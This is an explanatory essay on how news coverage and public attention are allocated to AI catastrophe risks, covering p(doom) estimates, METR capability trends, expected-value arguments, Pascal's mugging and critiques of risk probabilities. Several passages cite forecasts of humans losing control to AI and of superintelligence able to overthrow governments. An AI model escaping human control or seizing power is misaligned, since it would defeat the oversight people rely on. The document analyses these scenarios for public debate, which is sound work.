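# How media and public attention are allocated to low-probability, high-stakes AI risks

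## What is public attention, and how likely are the AI risks that compete for it?

Public attention is the share of a society's limited news coverage and concern that goes to one issue. Warnings that artificial intelligence (AI) may soon transform or even destroy human society compete for this attention with wars, elections, the cost of living and the harms AI already causes.

Both the news media and individual people have limited room for public issues. A newspaper's front page holds perhaps half a dozen stories, and a half-hour television bulletin in the United States has about 22 minutes for news after advertisements. A website has room for more stories, but it has only one top slot, a fixed number of reporters, and readers who leave after a few minutes. Individual people have even less room. Gallup has long asked Americans to name the most important problem facing the country, and they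 tend to name one or two, though they would agree, if asked, that dozens of others are serious.

Agenda-setting connects the two limits, because the amount of coverage an issue gets changes how important the public thinks it is. Maxwell McCombs and Donald Shaw named the effect in *The Agenda-Setting Function of Mass Media* (1972). They interviewed undecided voters in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, during the 1968 presidential campaign, and found that the voters' ranking of issues closely matched the space that news outlets had given them. This match doesn't establish that coverage shaped the voters' views, since editors also follow their audiences, and an event such as a war raises both coverage and public worry.

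Arguments about AI coverage often run together four different quantities:

- the volume of coverage, which researchers count in articles, minutes or front pages;
- awareness, the share of people who have heard of a risk;
- belief, the share who think the risk is real;
- salience, how important the issue is to someone compared with other issues.

Any of these can change without the others. A researcher's resignation post about AI drew more than 110 million views in September 2026, but that number measured reach, since a reader could learn of the warning and think it absurd. Belief can also far exceed salience. SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026), a blog essay, cites a 2025 YouGov poll in which 53% of American adults thought it at least somewhat likely that AI would destroy humanity, and asks why so few of them behave differently.

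Specialists show a similar split. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) surveyed 111 people with postgraduate training or professional experience in machine learning. Of these, 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. Yet 42% agreed that artificial general intelligence, defined in the survey as AI better at scientific research than the best human scientists, is too far away to be worth worrying about. Those shares add up to 119%, so at least about a fifth of the sample must have agreed with both statements, considering the danger a proper concern for researchers but not a pressing one.

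### Two probabilities inside one number

The usual shorthand for the danger is p(doom), a person's own estimate of the probability that AI causes a catastrophe such as extinction. The term began as insiders' slang, but by September 2026 general news sites were explaining it, as *Here's how AI could kill us all* (Scribner, 2026) did in Axios. Existential risk, a more formal term, means a risk of human extinction or of an equally permanent loss of humanity's prospects.

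A p(doom) figure rolls together two judgements that a reader needs to keep apart. One is about progress: whether AI will soon become transformative, meaning that it changes the economy and society at least as much as the industrial revolution did. The other is about the outcome: whether progress of that kind ends in catastrophe. Suppose someone gives rapid, transformative progress a 20% chance, and thinks that if it comes there is a 10% chance of catastrophe. Then

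0.20 × 0.10 = 0.02

and the chance of catastrophe by this route is 2%. The same person expects an 18% chance of a world that AI has transformed without catastrophe, nine times the chance of the disaster. Someone who cared only about the 2% would miss most of what the estimate implies.

Two people can also reach the same p(doom) from different estimates. One might get 10% from a 20% chance of rapid AI progress and a 50% chance that it goes wrong, and the other from a 50% chance of rapid progress and a 20% chance that it goes wrong. The first would change their mind mostly on news about how fast AI is improving, while the second would learn more from news about whether companies can control what they build.

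The calculation also leaves out catastrophes that AI could contribute to without rapid progress. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* lists criminals or states using AI to design biological weapons or cripple infrastructure among the paths that people classify as "doom". If the person in the example put the chance of catastrophe at 1% in the 80% of cases without rapid progress, the total would rise by 0.8 percentage points to 2.8%.

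*The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* (Williams, 2026) breaks the case for imminent change into three claims. The first is that AI systems will automate most of the work of building better AI, which will speed up progress (recursive self-improvement). The second is that this will quickly produce systems far more capable than the best humans at almost every intellectual task (superintelligence). The third is that superintelligence will remake the world very soon after it arrives, whereas electricity and the internet took decades. Someone could accept the first claim and still doubt the third.

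### The range of estimates in 2026

The most widely circulated figures in 2026 came from people who build AI. Evan Hubinger, who leads the Alignment Science team at the AI company Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills all humans at ">10% within the next decade". *Stop trusting the extinction math* (Shendruk, 2026) quotes this estimate in order to attack it. Further estimates come from *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), a podcast debate between Ege Erdil of Google DeepMind and Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (Mowshowitz, 2026) relays two more from Christiano, a former head of alignment at OpenAI who joined its board in September.

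| Who | Event | Period or condition | Estimate | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ege Erdil | Intelligence explosion giving AI better than any human expert | Before 2029 | About 20% | Patel |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | The same | Before 2029 | Over 50% | Patel |
| Paul Christiano | Superintelligence able to overthrow the government | Within a year, with no slowdown | 1 in 3 | Mowshowitz |
| Paul Christiano | Things end disastrously | If development goes ahead at full speed | 50% | Mowshowitz |
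| Evan Hubinger | Human extinction | Within a decade | Over 10% | Axios |
| Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic | Things go "really, really badly" | None given | 25% (said in 2025) | Axios |
| Geoffrey Hinton, Nobel laureate | Human extinction | None given | 10–20% | Axios |
| Roman Yampolskiy, computer scientist | Existential catastrophe | None given | 99% | Field |
| Yann LeCun, AI pioneer | Existential catastrophe | None given | Effectively zero | Field |

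These estimates answer different questions. Amodei's 25% covers bad outcomes well short of extinction, so the gap between it and Hubinger's 10% doesn't show that Amodei is more worried. Multiplying Christiano's two figures to get one in six would be a mistake, because the 50% is conditional on a decision to press ahead and has no one-year limit, while the 1 in 3 covers only the coming year.

People also easily lose or change a forecast's conditions and dates when they retell it. Patel opened the debate by saying Kokotajlo thinks AI will probably kill everyone within a few years. Kokotajlo immediately corrected this, saying that humans will probably lose control to AI systems within a couple of years unless AI companies slow down substantially. Shendruk's column restates Hubinger's decade as "by 2030", which cuts the period by more than half. Patel's written summary gives Erdil's estimate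 as "around 20%", but Erdil's own words were "10-20%".

Famous names are a poor sample of expert opinion. In Field's survey, 43% agreed that people generally overstate catastrophic risks from AI. On a five-point scale of agreement with that statement, safety researchers averaged 1.57 and industry engineers and researchers averaged 3.57. The survey was small. Field emailed 1,090 people and about one in ten replied, most of them academics, and the safety researchers came largely from a single fellowship programme. But the disagreement is too wide for sampling alone to explain. Researchers seem more worried in a later report, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026), which describes a survey in which more than half of AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping work on the most advanced systems. But someone could hold that view about policy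 with a p(doom) of 2% or 50%. Whether p(doom) estimates deserve trust is a separate dispute, and Shendruk objects that no data support them.

### Why rapid progress no longer looks remote

Estimates of AI progress rest on firmer evidence than estimates of catastrophe, because researchers can test what AI does now and track the change. The best-known measure comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the length of task, measured by how long a human expert needs, at which the model should succeed half the time. METR gives models a large set of tasks that people have also done and works out how the success rate falls as tasks get longer. A ten-hour horizon refers to the expert's working time, not the model's. The model may finish a ten-hour task in minutes, and it fails at half of such tasks.

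In March 2025 the longest time horizon was about an hour. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives the doubling time in METR's earlier chart as four months, which is an eightfold rise each year. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues updated the chart with more open-ended tasks and tasks that should take people far longer. They found that some capabilities were still improving exponentially (*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026).

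The growth rate of METR's time horizons is better established than their absolute length. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a reanalysis by the pseudonymous forum contributor ErnestScribbler (2026), allowed for uncertainty about how long the tasks really take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error as large as the usual spread between one person and another would shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

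The tasks also leave out work that calls for judgement, and models did much worse when METR's researchers tried them on it. According to Newsroom America, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of them useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A feedback loop in AI research would need this kind of judgement to choose what to research next.

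The other doubt is about real workplaces. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares projections from METR's data with what OpenAI and Google report from internal use, at the stricter standard of 80% success. One projection gave the best models a horizon of 26.7 hours at the start of September, 133 times the central estimate of about twelve minutes for OpenAI's own work. This is a serious objection to reading the chart as a measure of what an AI employee can do. It also applies to the pace of progress, because the horizon for OpenAI's internal work grew much more slowly from June to October than the projections implied. The horizon did grow, though, and Naam calls the capabilities that AI shows in real work impressive.

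Forecasters sharply shortened their timelines that autumn. In early November, METR had estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress at about twice its historical rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI itself accounted for perhaps 80% of the speed-up. In response, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, all came to expect a "superhuman AI researcher" during 2027, barring a deliberate slowdown. They define this roughly as the point at which a company would rather keep its AI researchers than the best human team in the world. In August, Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress in the group, had put the chance of reaching that point before 2029 at only 50%. Others thought the group had changed its forecast too much. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, put the chance for 2027 at somewhat under 50% and worried that people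 were treating superintelligence in 2027 as the baseline rather than as one possibility.

Erdil was the doubter in Patel's debate, with a median date of 2040 for full automation. Even so, Erdil gave a 10–20% chance of an intelligence explosion within about three years, and agreed with Kokotajlo that society needs a plan for it. Others are more sceptical, but an event is not remote if a doubter at a leading laboratory gives it those odds.

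### Is 10% low?

As a forecast, a 10% chance of extinction by the end of the decade is a low probability, since someone who gives that number expects humanity to survive. Axios notes that inside AI labs such a number can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about an unprecedented technology.

For a safety risk, 10% is extraordinarily high. Spread evenly over ten years, it is about 1% a year, and almost nobody would accept that risk from a plane, a drug or a nuclear reactor. Axios imagines a head of safety at Boeing telling passengers before take-off that the next generation of aircraft has a one-in-ten chance of ending in catastrophe, and that the company does not yet know how to make it safe. The comparison is imperfect, since engineers can draw on long records of flights and failures, and no such record exists for superintelligence. But it explains why people outside the field were alarmed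 by an estimate that was familiar to Hubinger's colleagues.

The label "low-probability" is therefore disputed from both sides. LeCun would call even 10% absurdly high, while Yampolskiy thinks catastrophe is at least as likely as not, and Christiano thinks the same if development goes ahead at full speed. The label fits extinction in the limited sense that Hubinger and Hinton, who both take the danger seriously, put its probability well below one half. It fits rapid progress poorly, because some forecasters now think such progress is more likely than not within about a year.

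## Does a small chance of a very large change justify sustained coverage?

The usual case for covering AI's most extreme possibilities is based on expected value, which is calculated by multiplying each possible outcome's value by its probability and adding the results. An unlikely event can contribute a lot to this total if its effects are large enough, which is why cities pay for flood barriers that they may need once in a century. By the same reasoning, editors should give space to a change that may never happen, because its consequences would be so large if it did.

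Shakeel Hashim argued in *The media reckons with AGI*, an essay for Nieman Lab's series of predictions for 2025, that newsrooms should seriously consider that artificial general intelligence (AGI) might arrive soon. Hashim edits Transformer, a publication about AI, and was then also grants director at Tarbell, which funds AI reporting. AGI here means AI that can match or surpass people across a wide range of cognitive tasks. Hashim acknowledged that the people at AI companies who expected it soon "could be wrong", as others had been before them, but thought AI was improving too fast to dismiss them. Hashim feared that journalists would repeat the mistake they made with climate change. After the NASA scientist James Hansen told the US Senate in 1988 that man-made climate change was real, imminent and potentially catastrophic, Hashim wrote, journalists spent decades giving equal time to both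 sides, and the public and politicians took the problem much less seriously than they should have.

The comparison with Hansen illustrates the harm that can result from ignoring a correct warning. It can't show that the warning about AI is correct, because Hashim chose a case in which the scientist turned out to be right.

The philosopher Richard Chappell gives a more abstract version of this argument in *The Basic Argument for AI Safety* (2026). When other philosophers confidently dismiss AI risk, he writes, it usually isn't clear whether they think the risk is negligible or think people should ignore it anyway. He tries to rule out both positions with very modest claims. He argues that superintelligence is a matter of time, and that a reasonable person should allow at least a 1% chance that it arrives within five years. In his view, nobody can be confident that humanity would long survive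 it, and even without a sudden jump in what AI can do, people might gradually lose control of their own affairs. Chappell concludes that society should not neglect a credible near-term danger of this size, so AI risk calls for urgent investigation and precautions.

Chappell's conclusion concerns research and precautions, and it takes further steps to get from there to a front page. The full argument for coverage has four premises:

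1. Rapid, transformative AI progress may come soon.
2. The stakes are very large.
3. Public attention can alter the outcome.
4. Coverage is now below the level at which another AI story is worth less than whatever it would displace.

Chappell defends only the claims about timing and stakes. Hashim relies on all four, but spends most of the essay on those same two.

### How likely, and how large?

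One commenter under Chappell's post thought even the 1% was too high, arguing that the chance of superintelligence in any given decade is far smaller and that today's language models lack abilities it would need, such as noticing what they cannot do and efficiently learning it. Another commenter replied with a rough estimate that started from a 25% chance of AGI over the next century, or 2.5% per decade if spread evenly. Dividing that by five for the coming decade, to be cautious, still leaves 0.5%, which this commenter thought worth worrying about given what AGI would do.

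Events since January have supported Chappell's view on this point, and even a doubter such as Ege Erdil puts the odds of an intelligence explosion at 10–20%. Such estimates may be guesswork, and they may not be reliable enough to support the argument, but putting the chance below 1% would require a good deal of confidence.

Chappell's 1% is the chance of superintelligence, though, and if superintelligence leads to disaster one time in ten, the risk of disaster is only 0.1%. The Stanford economist Charles Jones worked out how this difference can change the conclusion in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025). He started from the roughly $10 million that US agencies use as the value of a life when they set safety policy. At that value, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than the country's annual output per person of about $85,000.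 This calculation counts only people alive now, so the stakes are very large even for someone who gives no weight to future generations.

In Jones's model, a 1% risk of extinction over the next decade or so justifies spending 15.8% of GDP a year to reduce it. If the risk is 0.1% and everything else is the same, the optimal spending is zero. Chappell's minimum of a 1% chance of superintelligence, combined with a one-in-ten chance of disaster, gives that 0.1% risk. Erdil's 10–20%, combined with the same one in ten, gives a risk of 1–2%, for which the optimal spending is 15.8% to 23.2% of GDP. The case has therefore become much stronger as forecasts have risen, and at Chappell's threshold it was weaker than the word "urgent" suggests. These results also depend on Jones's guesses about how much risk the money could remove.

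Deaths are only part of what is at stake. Hashim's list includes the automation of much knowledge work, faster science, an economic boom, permanent changes in warfare, and profound effects on democracy. Most of these could happen without any catastrophe. A full calculation would include them all, and journalism about them might do more good than journalism about extinction, since governments have long experience with unemployment and monopolies but none with superintelligence.

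### What one more story is worth

An editor can't choose how much attention the world pays to AI, only whether to run one more story. For a single kind of harm, the value of that story is

p × L × m

where p is the probability of the harm, L is the loss if it happens, and m is the share of the expected loss that the story averts. The figures in this example are invented.

| Subject of the story | p | L (deaths) | m | Lives saved, on average |
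|---|---|---|---|---|
| A certain harm | 100% | 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 |
| A possible catastrophe | 1% | 10 million | 1 in 1 million | 0.1 |
| The same catastrophe, at break-even | 1% | 10 million | 1 in 100,000 | 1 |

The expected loss from the catastrophe is 100,000 deaths, a hundred times the loss from the certain harm. But the share of the loss that a story averts, m, is a thousand times smaller for the catastrophe, so a story about it is worth only a tenth as much as one about the certain harm. The two stories would be worth the same if m for the catastrophe were one in 100,000.

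A larger catastrophe reduces the effect an article needs to have, but large stakes alone don't settle whether coverage is justified. If L were the death of all eight billion people, m would need to be only one in 80 million. But an editor can't distinguish an article that averts one part in 80 million of a catastrophe from one that averts nothing or makes the catastrophe slightly more likely, so an advocate of coverage can't just assume that a good article does at least that much.

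Jones reached a similar result for money. His rule also multiplies three things: how effective the spending is, how large the risk is, and how much people value their remaining lives. Jones was unsure of all three, so he ran the model 10 million times with inputs drawn from wide ranges. The best amount to spend averaged 8.1% of GDP a year, but it was zero in about a third of the runs, mostly because a low risk coincided with spending that did little to reduce it. When he raised the maximum risk from 2% to 10%, the best amount was still zero in 12.8% of runs.

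The value of m also falls as stories accumulate, because later stories mostly repeat what people learned from earlier ones. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the year's first story about the catastrophe averts one part in 10,000 of the expected loss, which saves ten lives. The tenth averts one part in 100,000 and saves one life, and the hundredth averts one part in a million and saves a tenth of a life. If a story about the certain harm always saves one life, a newsroom should run ten stories on the catastrophe and give the next space to the certain harm.

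The premise that coverage is too low assumes that additional stories would still add much. The best-known figure supporting it is Hashim's estimate, from around the start of 2025, that only about 20 journalists in the world covered AI full-time and roughly 100 part-time. That is tiny for a subject that Hashim thought might be the most consequential story of our time, but Hashim's job was to fund more AI reporting. Civic Tech Field Guide's *Tarbell Center for AI Journalism* lists Coefficient Giving and the Future of Life Institute among Tarbell's funders, and both also fund work against extreme AI risks. The estimate is probably out of date too. By October 2026, NPR had a team covering AI, and Sánchez, Rose and colleagues (2026) called the subject an increasingly important and fast-moving beat in *For reporters covering AI, keeping up with story*.

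A headcount also doesn't measure what the next article would add. In *Lazy Journalism At The 'End Of The World'*, Bode (2026) complained that the press had spent weeks falsely telling the public that software had gained human-level awareness and was about to kill everyone. Bode thought the technology industry had talked reporters into it. If that is right, one more article repeating a warning in September 2026 had almost no value and perhaps did harm.

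Bode and Hashim disagree less than they appear to, because there can be too many articles that repeat warnings and too few reporters able to check them. Much of what Hashim asked for was scrutiny of how the police and military would use or abuse AGI, what it might do to inequality, and whether governments were doing enough about catastrophic risks. Such articles may well still be scarce. An editor who makes room for a story about extinction may also drop another story about AI. Lennard (2026) objects in *Tech CEOs' Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI* that talk of apocalypse draws attention away from data centres and AI weapons.

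### Why one large story would not be enough

The argument so far could be satisfied by a single large investigation, followed by a return to normal news. The case for sustained coverage rests partly on how quickly the estimates change. After Daniel Kokotajlo's group shortened its timelines in the autumn of 2026, a reader who had seen only an article from August would have had a badly outdated picture. In the invented example, raising p from 1% to 2% would increase the number of worthwhile stories from ten to twenty. The same rule should reduce coverage when forecasts fall, so anyone who had used the argument to ask for more coverage would have to accept less if AI progress stalled for two years.

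Timing also affects m. A report on a weak clause in a bill is useful while legislators can still amend it, and a report on a flawed safety test is most useful before the company releases the model. Hashim warned that journalists were quickly running out of time to respond, and that some of history's most consequential decisions might otherwise pass without scrutiny. Because nobody knows in advance which decisions those will be, a newsroom that follows the subject all year has a better chance of reporting on them in time than one that saves its effort for a single large project.

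Journalists also need time to learn the subject. The Tarbell Fellowship, which trains journalists to cover AI, lasts a year and includes a 10-week course and nine months in a newsroom (Roush, 2026). An editor who waits until the danger is obvious will have to rely on reporters who can't yet tell a strong result from a press release and haven't earned the trust of sources inside AI companies. This is a much stronger reason to keep specialists on staff than to keep AI on the front page. A good AI reporter might be worth the salary even in a quiet month when they publish little about catastrophe.

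### Attention can also make things worse

Coverage is worth sustaining only if it can change something. The best evidence that it can is an experiment that took nearly five years to arrange, reported in *How the News Media Activate Public Expression and Influence National Agendas* (King, Schneer and White, 2017). The researchers recruited 48 mostly small American news outlets. Groups of two to five outlets agreed to publish articles at the same time on the same subject, within a policy area such as immigration, climate or jobs. The researchers picked two consecutive weeks in which they expected similar news, and randomly chose which one would get the articles. This separates the effect of coverage from editors' tendency to cover what people are already talking about.

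Over the week, the articles added 13,166 Twitter posts about the whole policy area. This equals 62.7% of a normal day's volume, or a rise of about 9% across the seven days, which is a large effect for a handful of articles in small outlets. But the experiment measured discussion rather than changes to laws or company plans, and AI was not among its 11 policy areas.

More discussion of AI might also push events the wrong way. *Spreading messages to help with the most important century* (Karnofsky, 2023) describes how this could happen. Holden Karnofsky, who then helped to run the grant-maker now called Coefficient Giving, imagines someone trying to persuade a friend that AI could soon be enormously powerful and that building it hastily could be dangerous. The friend accepts the claim about power first, because it is easier to understand, and rushes to make sure that the right country or company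 builds AI before anyone else. Karnofsky had seen this happen in several significant cases, which he declined to name, and worried most about people in and around governments, particularly in national security. He thought one could even argue, though he disagreed, that efforts to raise awareness of AI's dangers had so far done more harm than good by drawing in investment.

Émile Torres spent ten years in the movement that many of the warnings come from. In *The Media Is Failing Us* (2026), Torres says that journalists who give the movement's members a platform often know little about its role in starting the race to superintelligence.

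In the formula, this objection means that m can be negative. The stakes then count against the story, because a large L multiplies harm as readily as benefit. Take the possible catastrophe again, with its expected loss of 100,000 deaths, and suppose that an article has a 60% chance of saving one life by making companies more careful and a 40% chance of costing two by speeding up their race. These numbers are invented too. The article will probably help, but its expected value is

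(0.6 × 1) − (0.4 × 2) = −0.2

and the editor would do better not to run it. Nobody knows the real odds. Anyone who argues from expected value has to count this possibility, and the simplest appeals to high stakes leave it out.

The standard reply is that informed scrutiny constrains companies. In 2024, Vox revealed that OpenAI had pressed departing employees to sign agreements not to criticise the company, with their shares at risk if they refused, and OpenAI soon dropped the practice. A 2023 Financial Times essay by the investor Ian Hogarth, which warned about a race to "God-like AI", reportedly helped create the political will for the British government's Frontier AI Taskforce, which Hogarth went on to chair. The introduction to *Scaling Laws* (Drew, 2026), a Lawfare podcast episode with two AI reporters, credits such reporters with helping lawmakers, regulators and civil society keep track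 of the field. This is a host praising guests, but it is plausible that reporting leads to new rules in this way.

Vox's investigation reported what one company was doing and gave readers something to object to. They would be unlikely to conclude from it that their own country should build AI faster. An article that says only that AI will soon be immensely powerful carries much more of the danger Karnofsky describes. He recommended explaining in more detail how an AI system could harm the people who build it and why a reassuring safety test might mislead. The danger from simple announcements of AI's power has probably also shrunk since 2023, because investors and governments already know that AI matters. On balance, the reply works for investigative reporting but does little for headlines about the end of the world.

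### What newsrooms owe citizens

Another argument for coverage does not need a value for m. When Hashim wrote, almost everyone who seriously engaged with the possibility of imminent AGI worked at an AI company, and without regulation those companies could make decisions that would affect all of humanity. Hashim called this "not acceptable". On this view, citizens have a right to know what powerful organisations plan to do to their world and to have some say in it. Newspapers cover trials and budget votes on similar grounds, even though their reports rarely change the outcome.

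The democratic argument depends far less on the forecasts. Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, told the Senate that AGI was "an entirely serious goal" for the companies. Someone who thinks they will fail still has reason to want reporting on the attempt, including the money and electricity it uses and the promises executives make to governments.

It also answers part of Karnofsky's worry. An editor who withheld accurate news about AI because voters might demand a faster race would be making the decision for them. Someone who cares only about consequences could accept that if the race were dangerous enough. Most journalists would not accept it, and a press that hid important facts for the public's own good would soon lose the trust it needs for its warnings to be useful.

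But the democratic argument gives little guidance on how much coverage these risks should get. Newsrooms also owe citizens an account of wars, courts, taxes and the AI systems that police forces and employers already use, and they cannot lead with all of these. The democratic argument sets a minimum, and expected value helps to decide how far above it to go. The democratic argument gives clearer guidance on what to cover. To have a say, citizens need to know who is building these systems, what the builders intend, what evidence supports the warnings and who disputes it. They also need to know who is giving the warnings and what those people stand to gain, which is much of what Torres asks journalists to report.

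## Can the probability estimates bear the weight of the argument?

Critics make two objections to the expected-value case for covering extreme AI risks. Some say that multiplying a tiny probability by enormous stakes leads to absurd conclusions, even when the probability is correct. Others say that the probabilities of AI catastrophe are guesses and shouldn't guide public decisions, even when they are large. People often raise both objections at once, but each needs a separate answer.

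### Pascal's mugging

In 2007, Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, gave the problem with tiny probabilities its usual name, Pascal's mugging. *Pascal's mugging* (Bostrom, 2009) presents it as a dialogue between the philosopher Blaise Pascal and an unarmed mugger.

The mugger asks for Pascal's wallet, which holds ten livres, and promises to bring back ten times as much the next day. Pascal puts the chance of this at about 1 in 1,000. The mugger then offers 2,000 times the money, which would be a good bet at those odds. Pascal still refuses, because he finds a promise of 20,000 livres much harder to believe than one of 100.

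The mugger then claims to have magical powers and to be able to grant any number of happy days of life. Pascal is almost sure that this is false, but he admits that he could be wrong. He puts the chance that the mugger has these powers and will use them to keep any promise, however generous, at one in ten quadrillion (a 1 followed by 16 zeros). The ten livres are worth one happy day to him. The mugger offers 1,000 quadrillion happy days, so Pascal can expect

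1,000 quadrillion × 1/(10 quadrillion) = 100

happy days in return for one. Pascal maximises expected value and sets no upper limit on the value of extra happy days, so he hands over the wallet.

Pascal could have escaped by insisting, as he did with the money, that bigger promises are less believable, but he gave up that defence when he accepted a single probability for every promise. Balfour's *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again* makes the defence harder to use by replacing the magic with human extinction. A stranger in a pub tells a descendant of Pascal that a plague is coming, and that buying the stranger a pint will save humanity, because the brewery funds a vaccine laboratory that can't pay its electricity bill. The descendant gives the plague one chance in a billion and the story about the pint one in a million, so the chance that both are true is one in a quadrillion. But if humanity survives,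 ten quadrillion people might live on Earth over the next billion years, so buying the pint would save ten lives on average.

The stranger adds that every action, even choosing which shop to drive to, has some minute chance of preventing or causing human extinction. An editor who accepted this reasoning would have to choose even between routine articles, such as a court report and a recipe, by guessing which was less likely to cause extinction.

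### Fanaticism and probability thresholds

In decision theory, "fanaticism" is the view that for any probability ε above zero, however small, and any finite value v, there is a finite value V so large that a chance ε of getting V is better than getting v for certain. Expected-value reasoning implies fanaticism if value has no upper limit, because the gamble has the higher expected value whenever V is greater than v/ε.

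Most people recoil from this, but *In defense of fanaticism* (Wilkinson, 2020) accepts it. Wilkinson imagines a donor with $2,000, who can either save one person from malaria for certain or pay for speculative physics research that has perhaps one chance in 10<sup>100</sup> of making infinitely many happy lives possible in the distant future. His own intuition favours the malaria charity, but he distrusts intuitions about small probabilities. In research he cites, jurors were as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence with a 1 in 100 chance of a false match as on evidence with a 1 in 1,000,000 chance. Many people also thought an operation with a 1% risk of permanent harm was no worse than one with no risk. This is good evidence that people wrongly treat 1% as zero, which matters for AI, but much weaker evidence that they are wrong to ignore one chance in 10<sup>100</sup>, which may be sensible.

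Wilkinson also has an argument that doesn't assume expected-value theory. Beckstead and Thomas (2023) give a vivid version in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*. God gives a dying person a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for one that gives ten years and works 99.9% of the time, which looks like an excellent trade. Each later trade multiplies the years by ten and lowers the probability by 0.1% of its current level. After 50,000 trades, the person has a ticket that promises 10<sup>50,000</sup> years but has less than one chance in 10<sup>21</sup> of working, and dies that night.

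Each trade seems wise, yet together they are a disaster. Beckstead and Thomas show that any theory of how to value such gambles must have at least one of three unpleasant features:

- It is reckless, and recommends giving up any sure thing for a minute chance of something vast enough. This is nearly the same as fanaticism.
- It is timid, and sometimes lets people refuse an unlimited gain to avoid a tiny drop in probability.
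- It is non-transitive, so that A can be better than B, and B better than C, without A being better than C.

Timidity has strange results, even though it sounds like common sense. One timid view is that value has an upper limit. On this view, if happy lives in distant galaxies had already brought the universe close to that limit, ending extreme poverty on Earth would add almost no value.

*How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility* (Monton, 2019) proposes a simpler solution, which is to treat very small probabilities as zero, whatever the stakes. As Wilkinson explains Monton's argument, people live only once and make too few decisions for the results of unlikely gambles to average out. Wilkinson replies that how well the whole world goes depends on countless decisions by many people, so even extreme gambles will succeed eventually. This reply works for independent gambles, but it works badly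 for news stories about AI extinction, which all concern the same possible event. If that event was never going to happen, none of the stories prevented it, however many were published.

Any threshold for ignoring small probabilities is somewhat arbitrary, and Beckstead and Thomas point out that the result also depends on how finely outcomes are divided. Suppose AI has a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe, split equally among a thousand different ways it could happen, so that each has a probability of 0.005%. A rule that excluded everything below 0.01% would exclude all thousand, and therefore the whole 5%. A workable rule has to add up the probabilities of related scenarios before applying the threshold.

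### Ten per cent and one in a billion

The table shows the expected loss from extinction at four probabilities, first among the eight billion people now alive and then among the ten quadrillion future people in Balfour's story.

| Probability of extinction | Expected deaths among people now alive | Expected loss of future lives |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 800 million | 1 quadrillion |
| 1% | 80 million | 100 trillion |
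| 1 in a billion | 8 | 10 million |
| 1 in a quadrillion | 0.000008 | 10 |

A 10% chance that AI kills everyone would be an emergency even if we counted only people alive today. Monton's rule of treating very small probabilities as zero doesn't help a sceptic here, because someone who treated 10% as zero would be willing to drink from one of ten glasses after hearing that one was poisoned. If the chance is one in a billion, the expected loss among living people is eight deaths, and the risk looks urgent only because of the enormous number of people who might live later. Pascal's mugger argues the same way, using a huge stake to make up for a tiny probability. The mugging objection is therefore weak against an estimate as high as Evan Hubinger's, but strong against anyone who says that AI deserves front-page coverage however small the risk.

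One advocate of work on AI risk wrote in a forum discussion that if the scenarios in which early AGI systems make large gains in capability had a combined probability of only 1%, they would deserve little attention, because the world has too many likelier problems. Charles Jones's model gives this view some support. In the model, the best amount to spend on reducing the risk is zero if, at that probability, only one in ten of those scenarios would end in extinction.

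Reasonable estimates can also fall below 1%. The From the New World essay *On the Reasonableness of Low Probabilities in Scaled Systems* uses coin tosses to show how quickly probabilities can shrink. The chance of 20 heads in a row is less than one in a million, and the chance of 40 is less than one in a trillion. The essay adds that earlier scientific and industrial revolutions slowed long before producing anything like superintelligence. But coin tosses are independent, whereas the steps towards an AI catastrophe may share a cause. If companies can't control one powerful system, they will probably struggle to control the next. The historical argument has also weakened as forecasts of rapid progress have risen.

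Even if a catastrophe is quite likely, the chance that a single article prevents it can be tiny. An article that saves one life on average by making the death of all eight billion people slightly less likely has a one-in-eight-billion chance of preventing that catastrophe. EA Forum's *Pascal's mugging* answers this worry by comparing work on large risks with voting, which few people call a mugging although one vote hardly ever decides an election. The comparison is fair where many articles together have a reasonable chance of changing what governments or companies do, but it doesn't justify every long shot. *Some thoughts on fanaticism* accepts that wearing a seat belt is sensible, but denies that a one-in-a-million chance of a very large gain therefore justifies every sacrifice.

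### The case against the numbers

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor agree that a 10% chance of extinction over a few decades would make AI a top priority. But in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2024), they deny that anyone has good grounds for such a figure. They consider three ways a forecaster might convince a sceptic and find that all three fail for AI extinction.

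Forecasters can estimate a risk by induction, using a set of similar past cases called a reference class. Car insurers, for example, use the accident records of similar drivers. Choosing a different set of drivers might change an insurer's estimate by 20%, which is good enough for setting a price. For AI, people have tried using the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution and accidents that caused mass deaths as reference classes. Narayanan and Kapoor think none of these helps predict whether companies will build superintelligence or lose control of it.

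Deduction works from a theory that researchers have reason to trust. Astronomers have never observed an asteroid impact large enough to threaten humanity, but they have observed thousands of small ones, and they understand how the frequency of impacts falls as their energy rises. They can also use physics to estimate how much dust would block enough sunlight to destroy agriculture. No comparable theory covers how AI will progress and how governments will respond. Some forecasters estimate how much computing AGI would need by comparing it with the human brain, but this comparison doesn't address whether people could control AGI.

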